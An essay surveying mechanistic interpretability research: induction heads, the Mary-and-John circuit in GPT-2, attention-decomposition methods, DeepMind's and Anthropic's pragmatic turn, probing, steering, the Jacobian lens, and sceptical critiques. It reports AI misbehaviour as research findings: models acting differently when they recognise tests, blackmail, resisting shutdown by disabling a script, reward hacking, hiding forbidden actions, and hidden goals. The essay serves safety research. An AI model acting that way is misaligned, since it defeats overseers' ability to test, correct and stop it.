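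In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before this, the loss was less than 0.15 nats lower on the 500th token than on the 50th (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats lower, so the model gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models never formed them and never gained much in-context learning.

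The models' mistakes changed as well. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs repeatedly, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, so the same continuing of repeated sequences that produces many correct predictions leads a model to wrongly predict "Dursley" again.

This timing doesn't prove that induction heads cause in-context learning. Models might gain a general ability to combine layers at this point, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. Olsson and colleagues also had only about 15 training snapshots for each large model, so the coincidence is less striking for those models.

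"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes an experiment that changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In the modified models, each key was a learned mixture of the keys at the current and previous positions, which gave a head access to the preceding token without help from an earlier head. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and models with more layers developed it sooner than they had without the change. The result supports a causal connection between induction heads and in-context learning, though it doesn't exclude additional mechanisms in large models.

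Removing heads gave the strongest evidence. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, removing induction heads clearly reduced in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues considered this only suggestive evidence that the heads were the main mechanism, because heads and MLP layers might produce in-context learning together. They did not remove heads from their full-scale models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters.

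In that model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that passed both tests on random tokens and also matched more abstract patterns. As the text moved from English to French to German, one head attended to the word in another language that corresponded to the next word. Another worked on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the first word is a month or a colour, the second is an animal or a fruit, and the digit depends on the combination. At the colon, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination. The researchers could describe what these heads did, but couldn't reverse engineer the mechanism.

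Later work adds causal evidence from newer models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted synthetic sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference. This is good evidence about the synthetic task, but the experiment didn't measure what share of ordinary in-context learning depends on induction heads.

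Researchers have also begun to explain how induction heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer and task. They found that movement along just three dimensions of the space of possible weights accounts for the heads' appearance, and that the training time before the heads appear grows with the square of the context length.

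### The circuit for Mary and John

Induction heads carry out one simple rule. In 2022, Wang and colleagues tried to explain a more ambitious example, how GPT-2 small completes an ordinary English sentence, from the words of the prompt to the answer. A person could complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the other. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does something similar, using a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups.

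| Group | Position where it acts | Attends mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | "went" | first "John" | copy information about "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate Token Heads | second "John" | first "John" | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction Heads | second "John" | "went" | give the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition Heads | "to" | second "John" | turn the Name Mover Heads' attention away from "John" |
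| Name Mover Heads | "to" | "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | "to" | "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | "to" | varies from head to head | copy the name when the Name Mover Heads are disabled |

They found these groups by working backwards from the answer with an intervention called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence of the same form with three unrelated names and saved one head's output. Then they ran the original sentence and substituted the saved output, but only where that head fed directly into a chosen target, such as the logits or the query of a later head. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell, the head had been supplying the target with useful information about the names. They first targeted the logits, which led them to the Name Mover Heads. Then they targeted the queries of those heads, which led them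 to the S-Inhibition Heads, and so on towards the start of the circuit.

This procedure partly explains why the Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" and not "John", which the attention pattern alone doesn't show. When Wang and colleagues patched the S-Inhibition Heads' effect on the Name Mover Heads' queries, attention moved from "Mary" towards the first "John". The S-Inhibition Heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about where that name first occurred, and the position signal matters more. Altering the position signal from the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads reduced the preference for "Mary", with at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but leaving it in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. So these earlier heads mostly pass on where "John" occurred, rather than the name itself.

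To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average. In the full model, the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. With the other heads replaced, 87% of this logit difference remained. They left all the MLP layers in place, so the circuit's 26 heads did not produce this result alone.

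A high score of this kind also doesn't show that a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came even closer to the full model's result, although it omits heads that the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the effects. The effects were similar when they removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, almost as large as the original logit difference. The circuit therefore omits parts of the model that can do much of what the removed heads do.

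The account predicted a new mistake. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name too should make it choose wrongly more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit, and that the S-Inhibition Heads attended to the second "Mary" in a way their account did not cover. Even so, an explanation of a capability ought to make predictions of this kind.

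Later research has recovered parts of the circuit by other methods. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) broke a model's weights into smaller components and again found heads that detect duplicates, inhibit attention to the repeated name and move the answer. In one duplicate-token head, the components most responsible for attention between the two "John"s were active mainly on "John", and removing them greatly weakened that attention.

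### Why a head attends where it does

Wang and colleagues could not explain why the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John". An attention score between two positions is a single number, so it doesn't show which properties of the two tokens produced it. Two methods from 2026 are meant to recover those properties.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start with a property that might matter, such as whether a word belongs to the category that the prompt asks about. They collect many queries $q$ and pair each with a key $k^{+}$ that has the matching property and a key $k^{-}$ that doesn't. Ideally, the two keys are alike in every other respect. Then they compute

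$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q^{\top} k^{+}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q^{\top} k^{-}\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all examples, and $q^{\top}k$ is a table of every entry of the query multiplied by every entry of the key. Anything the two conditions share cancels out, so $\Delta C$ contains only the interactions due to the chosen property. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$, which breaks the matrix into a ranked series of paired directions, then gives the query and key directions that represent the property. In a small model trained on data with known properties, the method found the right number of dimensions as long as the head had enough room to represent the properties separately.

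Lee and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. In Llama, they examined heads that attend to the members of a category, such as the fruits in a mixed list. Each of five categories corresponded to a single direction. When they swapped the components along these directions between the keys of two items, such as a fruit and an animal, much of the attention moved from one to the other. Swapping random components of the same size had much less effect. Some attention did not move, so the heads must also use properties that the method had not captured.

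Other prompts described nine objects in nine boxes and ended with a question such as which box holds the jam. Some heads found the box using both the object's place in the order (the jam came second) and its identity (it is jam). The order took up two or three dimensions and the identity nine or ten. Changing either one alone moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it.

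Because attention scores are linear in the query, Lee and colleagues could split each score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. In one example, the order part gave a higher score to one wrong box, and the identity part gave a higher score to a different wrong box. The softmax can hide such errors because it leaves little weight on positions with lower scores. The method could therefore help researchers study mistakes about a supplied text, but they have to decide in advance which properties to look for.

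The ACC++ method does not require that choice. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, building on earlier work on GPT-2 small. In that work, *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) used a singular value decomposition of a head's $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ to split each attention score into 64 terms, one for each pair of directions. On the Mary and John task, 20 or fewer of these terms, and often just two or three, accounted for most of the score. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats such directions as gates that control what information passes through a head.

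ACC++ starts from one head attending from one token to another. It splits the residual stream at each token into the contributions of the earlier components, and splits each contribution further along the head's singular directions. Each piece is a possible signal. The method estimates how much each signal raised the attention weight, then removes the most important ones until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals count as the cause of the attention. If a signal came from another head, the method repeats this procedure for that head. ACC++ builds the whole circuit from one run of the model on one prompt, without comparison sentences or a substitute model.

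Franco and colleagues traced the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. In Gemma, the average circuit had 87 nodes and 215 connections, compared with 688 and 7,086 under the previous version of the method. They then had a language model write a short description of each signal. A signal counted as interpretable if its description fitted texts where the signal was strong better than it fitted random texts. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. The test is lenient because a description can pass without being very good, and the judge was also a language model.

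The most interesting result is that a Name Mover Head in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had already identified, attends to the right name for different reasons in different sentences. It is correct to say that the head attends to the right name and copies it, but this description covers both of the following cases. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer is the second of the two names. The head attends to "Kelly" because four earlier heads mark it with a signal whose automatic description is "second item in a parallel pair". When the right answer is the first name, as in the sentence about Mary and John, this signal can't identify it, and the head relies on more general signals about parallel structure.

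The factors that change the circuit also differ between models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit varied mainly with the order of the names, while in Pythia it varied more with the wording of the sentence. Franco and colleagues also compared English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits for these languages shared many components but used partly different signals, and more closely related languages had more similar circuits. Franco and colleagues regard this last finding as suggestive because it rests on only six pairs of languages.

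ACC++ can also identify a signal that an MLP layer wrote, but it doesn't trace what caused the layer to write it. This is a large gap, because MLP layers contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues expected that researchers who ignored MLP layers would understand less than the remaining third, since many attention heads interact with those layers.

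## Interpretability directed at specific safety tasks

The circuit for Mary and John covers one kind of sentence in one small model. Some researchers have concluded that they should explain only as much of a model as a particular problem requires. A developer who wants a model to behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use has to find what makes it act differently in the two settings, but doesn't have to explain how it does arithmetic. Two leading teams have moved towards this view, Google DeepMind's in 2025 and Anthropic's in 2026.

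### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind explained their decision in a December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their main priority is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to turn out well. They had hoped that reverse engineering whole networks would help, but were disappointed by how little progress anyone, including themselves, had made.

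They give several reasons for the slow progress. Superposition makes features hard to separate, especially when a feature is spread across layers. Networks also compensate for damage, as GPT-2 small did when its backup heads took over, so interventions give unclear results. Sparse autoencoders still leave part of the activations unexplained. The behaviour that matters most now often involves long written reasoning and repeated use of outside tools, whereas the Mary and John circuit explains a single token. Gao's preferred alternative, training models to be interpretable from the start, showed no sign of becoming cheap enough for the most capable models.

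The team thinks a network has some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also improve its performance. They think interpretability has succeeded by studying the legible part, and they are willing to leave the rest unexplained. Nanda had been blunter in a podcast interview earlier in 2025. According to excerpts in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and saw no realistic route to the robust guarantees some people want from it. In the post, the team calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and asks only that more researchers work on something else.

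The team also broadened its scope to include any project that either uses a model's internals or aims to understand the model, where it used to require both. Changing a model's activations to control its behaviour now qualifies, even if nobody learns why the change works. So does explaining a model's behaviour from its written reasoning, an approach that Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude from mechanistic interpretability.

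### Proxy tasks

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders could reconstruct activations from a few features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell what a smaller error would let anyone do. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), Nanda, who leads the team, says that he learned very little in the first half of that year, and that the work became more productive once the team asked what the technique was useful for.

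They now try to ground each project in a proxy task, an objective task that researchers can attempt on today's models. Success on it is evidence of progress towards a goal they can't yet test directly, which they call a North Star. If the North Star is that future models don't act differently when tested, the proxy task might be to stop a current model from doing so. To judge a proxy task, researchers should ask whether succeeding at it would make them believe they were closer to the North Star.

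A proxy task can also test understanding. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, tried to discover it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* praises this work but notes that the investigators had access to a dataset that included the suspicious documents used to train the goal, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

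Often the task is to make a prediction and check it. If a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. The team prefers predictions about behaviour to predictions about other interpretability concepts. For example, they might predict that a vector built from prompts about testing will make a model resort to blackmail more often. They consider confirming such a prediction better evidence than finding that a feature has some causal effect and that the texts that activate it seem to be about tests.

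Some projects can begin with exploration instead of a proxy task. In one that the team supervised, researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it was made from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model was fairly good at continuing from "Wait", so the researchers guessed that it could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they generated text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. For such exploratory work, the team advises setting a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a test like this one.

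In another project, on hallucination, researchers using sparse autoencoders came across features that seemed to indicate whether the model knew facts about the person or thing named in the prompt. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to a simple question. The team thinks the project mattered more as evidence that sparse autoencoders can reveal unexpected things than for what it showed about hallucination, though someone trying to explain hallucination would probably value the findings about hallucination more.

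### How probing and steering work

The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering. Probing and steering use the model's activations, but neither requires finding a circuit.

Suppose a developer wants a probe that detects when a model is cheating on a task.

1. The developer collects texts in which the model cheats and texts in which it doesn't, and labels them.
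2. The developer runs the model on each text and saves the residual stream $h$ at a chosen layer and token position.
3. A training procedure finds a vector $w$ and a number $b$ that make $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ close to 1 for cheating and close to 0 otherwise. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.
4. The developer tests the probe on new texts, preferably of a different kind from those in step 1.

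A probe leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The model already computes the activation vector $h$, so checking it takes little more than one dot product, and probes can run constantly. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating rather than by doing the intended task) in real time. The main danger is that a probe picks up on something that merely accompanies cheating in the training texts, such as a topic or writing style.

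Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. To make a model act as if it isn't being tested, a researcher can run it on two prompts, one indicating that this is a test and the other that the model is talking to a real user. The difference between the activations is a steering vector:

$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{user}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

If the activations were $(3, 1, 2)$ and $(1, 1, 2)$, $v$ would be $(2, 0, 0)$, since only the first number differs. The researcher then runs the model on the real evaluation, replacing $h$ with $h'$ at the chosen layer as the model writes. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. A value that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large makes the text incoherent. Adding $v$ instead of subtracting it pushes the model in the opposite direction.

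Unlike a probe, steering is an intervention, so it can show that a direction affects behaviour. It doesn't show which heads or MLP layers use the direction. The steering vector also contains every other difference between the two prompts, including accidental differences in wording.

### Two worked cases

The post's main example of steering comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. A team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for this evaluation awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although the DeepMind team would have expected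 them to make steering against such an abstract concept easier.

This is good evidence that a developer can get useful results from steering without understanding much about a model. Better test data would have been hard to produce, since the model can recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most easy ways of making realistic tests. But we can't infer from the 8% figure how often the model would misbehave in real use. The vector might contain something related to misalignment and cause the bad behaviour itself. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises this possibility but says it probably isn't what happened here. It also describes the tests as highly contrived and says that steering only partly solved the problem.

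Some of the vectors Lindsey's team tried stopped the model from ever mentioning that it was being tested, but didn't lead it to blackmail anyone. So the result depends on the choice of vector, and the model's silence about a test isn't enough to show that steering has worked. The project started when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use, rather than with a proxy task. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research.

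The DeepMind team didn't need access to the model's internals in their own example. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that the machine would shut down before it had finished them all. The model could prevent this by disabling a script, and it sometimes did, even when the instructions said "please let us shut you down". This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

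Changing the prompt was an intervention, and it supported an explanation that might have taken months to reach with a circuit diagram. But the research organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team speculates that models specialised for coding may tend to pursue anything resembling a coding puzzle, but it couldn't examine the Codex models because OpenAI hasn't released their weights.

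### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly worked on a long-term programme to understand fully how models work, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research that it expected to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

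Reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The easiest method in the shutdown case could therefore fail on later models, which creates a more urgent need for tools that read activations directly. This is consistent with the DeepMind team's advice to use more complicated methods when simple ones stop working.

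Models have also done things that need explaining. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led it to act that way, and they then have to explain the answer to the public. This requires more than an attention pattern but less than a full account of the model's weights.

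The team now focuses on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research on model cognition and on generalisation, which is how a model's training affects its behaviour in new situations. Lindsey wants interpretability to help predict how training will shape a model's alignment, which requires more than detecting known problems.

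Researchers kept studying weights during the shift. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson studied a very small one-layer transformer from Anthropic. They looked for connections between interpretable components that superposition creates but that don't help the model and may harm it. If researchers could reliably identify these connections, they could hope to remove them and read the remaining weights more like a program, which is the older ambition.

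### The Jacobian lens

Lindsey's update also mentions research that describes model cognition at other levels of abstraction. An important example is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It converts the residual stream at a middle layer into a list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later in the text.

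An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's unembedding matrix to the middle layer as if it were the last one. This works badly in early layers, where the model may represent the same concept by a different direction. The Jacobian lens estimates how to translate from one layer's directions to the other's. The paper writes $h_{\ell,t}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and asks how a tiny change to it would affect the final layer's stream at the same or a later position $t'$. The answer is a Jacobian, a table with one entry for each pair of numbers in the two vectors. If raising the third number in $h_{\ell,t}$ by 0.01 raises the fifth number in the final stream by 0.02, for example, the entry for that pair is 2. The lens averages these tables:

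$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the final layer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a thousand prompts and all pairs of positions with $t'$ at or after $t$. Vectors are columns, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before unembedding. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The averaging matters because, on a single prompt, a concept's effect on the output depends on how the model uses it. The average retains an activation's general tendency to make the model output a word.

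When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. As it did, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", none of which the model wrote. In alignment tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. Removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour, much as steering had.

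Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the activations that can be built from a few of these word directions. They argue that it works like the "global workspace" proposed in neuroscience, a limited store of information that many brain processes can use. A model with its J-space suppressed still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment with a Spanish passage. After an intervention on the J-space, Claude answered a question with "Victor Hugo", a French writer, but still continued the passage in good Spanish. Claude apparently had more than one way to use the fact that the text was in Spanish.

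The workspace account also led to a surprising prediction: changing what a model *would* say if interrupted should change how it thinks when it isn't interrupted. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when asked to stop and reflect. Its behaviour improved even in conversations without such a request. Removing the new ethical concepts from the J-space largely undid the improvement, which is stronger evidence for the account than a list of plausible words.

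The lens shows what a model represents at a given point, but not how the model computed it. If "fake" appears in the lens's output at a token position, an attention head may have copied the information from elsewhere or an MLP layer may have computed it there, and the output would be the same in both cases. The lens also handles only concepts that correspond to single tokens, unless researchers extend it, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

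Some of that noise comes from token positions that distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced it by grouping similar activations, computing a separate Jacobian for each group and giving little weight to groups that produced poor readings. With the resulting J++ lens, they found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. But *J Lens a Failed Replication on GPT 2* reports that the original lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Both GPT-2 models are tiny compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result doesn't refute Anthropic's findings, but it means developers should check the lens on each new model.

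Another Anthropic method describes activations in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked the cases with independent methods.

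### Will today's methods work on the next model?

A method that performs best on today's tasks may fail on a later model, and if nobody knows why it worked, the failure may go unnoticed. For example, developers might steer a future model to suppress its evaluation awareness, its ability to recognise tests. If the steering no longer works, the model could recognise the tests and behave perfectly in them, and the developers would measure a misalignment rate of 0%, just as they would if the model were aligned. Gao defends full understanding partly because of this worry.

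Choosing methods by their scores may also discourage the research that would explain them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay criticising the DeepMind position, points out that interpretability has overhead that black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, don't. If both compete on the same tasks, the research that survives is whatever scored well enough, "not whatever produced understanding". The essay adds that natural language autoencoders may fail by both standards, because researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be a hallucination.

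A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more broadly that researchers who insist on a practical payoff within ten years may miss the most important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that people who think such improvements can greatly reduce the risk should generally favour them. The DeepMind team accepts that some of the field should do curiosity-driven research, though its members disagree about how much. They think the field already does too much of it because researchers enjoy it.

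On later models, they reply that the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models, at least if those systems arrive soon. They say anyone who expects something very different should be less excited about nearly all empirical safety research, not just theirs. They concede that more basic research on deep learning might then be the sounder choice. But they think it is hard to tell which results would carry over to a new kind of system, and that much existing interpretability work doesn't carry over well. They also warn against trusting a proxy task for too long. A lie detector that only detects when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception. Researchers should therefore keep looking for ways that progress on a task could fail to advance its North Star, and change the task when that happens.

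I think this answers the charge that the approach is careless, but it doesn't solve the problem of silent failure. Researchers can look for a failure only if they have some idea of what it would look like. One partial solution is to test methods on models that developers have deliberately trained to have a flaw. If steering doesn't bring out that flaw, they know the steering doesn't work. The DeepMind team considers such models useful but far from perfect, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

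In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour. If this holds for other models, developers could examine those connections to identify steering vectors that are unlikely to work before relying on them, without understanding the rest of the network.

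## The case against explaining models by their mechanisms

While the DeepMind and Anthropic teams changed what they use interpretability for, other researchers think the field deserves far less money and talent. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, co-wrote *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* in May 2025, a month after Amodei's essay on an MRI for AI. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that language models are complex systems, which scientists rarely understand by starting from the smallest parts. They add that no explanation short enough for a person to grasp could capture a model this large, and that about 15 years of attempts have produced almost nothing of lasting use. They would rather study high-level representations. They would let some mechanistic work continue, but with fewer resources and on the assumption that it will fail.

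These premises support two different objections. If mechanisms are the wrong level of description, we would learn little about behaviour from a complete circuit diagram, even if we could read it. If mechanisms are beyond human understanding, a readable diagram would be valuable, but nobody will ever have one. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, had already raised a third objection, that even a correct and readable explanation would do little to make a model safer. Answering one of these objections does not answer the other two.

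### Weather forecasts don't start from molecules

Hendrycks and Hiscott use "complex system" to mean a system with a huge number of components joined by many weak, nonlinear connections, and with properties that a handful of the same components would not have. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's actions by adding up the contributions of single neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott think neural networks are complex systems too, because deep learning researchers found that more complex networks were more powerful and accepted the resulting opacity.

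Their main evidence from AI itself is that models often keep the same overall behaviour when someone removes entire layers. They infer that individual components reveal much less than the organisation between them. But a component that the network can do without may still help produce the behaviour when it is present, like the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small that have backups. And a circuit is supposed to describe the organisation between components.

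Meteorologists can ignore molecules because they have reliable laws for pressure, temperature and moisture. Nobody has comparable laws for language models, so the comparison with weather is a reason to look for a higher level of description, but it doesn't show that a good one exists.

Hendrycks and Hiscott favor representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. It treats patterns of activity across many neurons as its basic units and detects, strengthens or suppresses them, typically with probes and steering vectors. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that the approach has made models more honest and harder to attack, and has removed knowledge that could be misused. It is closer to mechanistic work than the contrast between "top-down" and "bottom-up" suggests. The Texas features in the Dallas circuit are also patterns across many neurons, and the circuit shows what activates them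 and what they activate. A developer who only wants a more honest model may not need that information, but someone who wants to know why a model gave three different wrong birthdays for the same person probably needs it.

Some versions of the objection don't depend on how good the tools are. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the behaviour of an advanced AI in its environment will plausibly be computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation predicts it faster than running the AI in that exact environment. Simplified models might still predict reliably in new conditions, but only within a limited scope. Segerie gives a simpler example of a system that consults a recipe book and follows it. Studying the network alone can't fully explain the resulting dinner, because part of the explanation is in the book.

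Both points are about principle, so better circuit diagrams won't change them. They limit what a description of the network can cover, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi already accept that limit. They don't show that the description is useless, since the network still explains why the system obeys the book. Experiments have to settle whether circuits or high-level representations better predict a particular behaviour, and the answer may differ between behaviours.

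### A terabyte in a paragraph

The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. A person can work with perhaps a paragraph at a time, which is less than a kilobyte, or about a billionth of a terabyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone can compress a model's behaviour that far. If it were possible, they argue, we could probably have built a far smaller and more efficient model to begin with. They quote a 2018 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

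An explanation can be made shorter by leaving things out, but Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to leave out how the model handles unusual cases. They think much of a model's complexity is there to handle those cases, and that a system is most likely to do something dangerous in them. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that people who look for explanations tend to search for general patterns, which "may cause them to overlook exceptions".

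This is a strong argument against expecting anyone to hold a whole model in mind at once. But no programmer holds a whole operating system in mind either, and Olah never promised a short explanation. A person who asks why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 to 36 + 59 needs to understand only the part of the model that does this, and the two paths can be described in a paragraph. Unusual cases are harder to account for, because an explanation of ordinary addition doesn't rule out another mechanism that takes over when, for instance, the numbers are part of a date. A much longer explanation might include every such exception, but then somebody would have to search it. One commenter on Segerie's post foresaw an AI that interprets the model, a second AI that interprets the interpretation, and so on.

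Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare models with people, who often can't explain their own decisions. A driver may be unable to say why they took one parking space and not the one beside it, because many small influences decided it. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we know more than we can tell". This is a good reason to distrust a model's account of itself, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the one. But researchers found the method that model actually used by looking inside it, which no one could do with the driver. Segerie, though sceptical of the field, grants that a neural network is easier to study than a brain, because researchers can save every activation, run the model slowly and test the effect of any change.

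Christopher Potts, who works on language models at Stanford, centres his reply on this advantage in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists study harder systems without giving up. But nobody wrote the algorithms they learn, and full access to a computation doesn't make it comprehensible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has argued that an AI does not think as we do, so its cognition may have no explanation that a human could understand. Segerie cites this argument with some reservations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this possibility alien concepts, and Potts's reply does not rule it out. Potts accepts that current approaches may not deliver the insight we need and takes this as a reason to find better ones.

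Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, seems to make the objection more rigorous. A commenter who had worked on circuit complexity noted that writing down what a general logic circuit does for every combination of inputs takes time exponential in the number of inputs. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* also concedes that it is probably impossible in general to tell deceptive behaviour in a model's weights from harmless randomness. For example, someone could hide a behaviour behind a password that can't be found by inspecting the weights. The essay replies that such results cover everything a network *could* contain, whereas training finds only systems that can be learned gradually from data, and these are unlikely to be as hard to read as a deliberately encrypted program. This seems right for behaviours that arise by accident in training,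 but it is less reassuring about those that someone hides on purpose.

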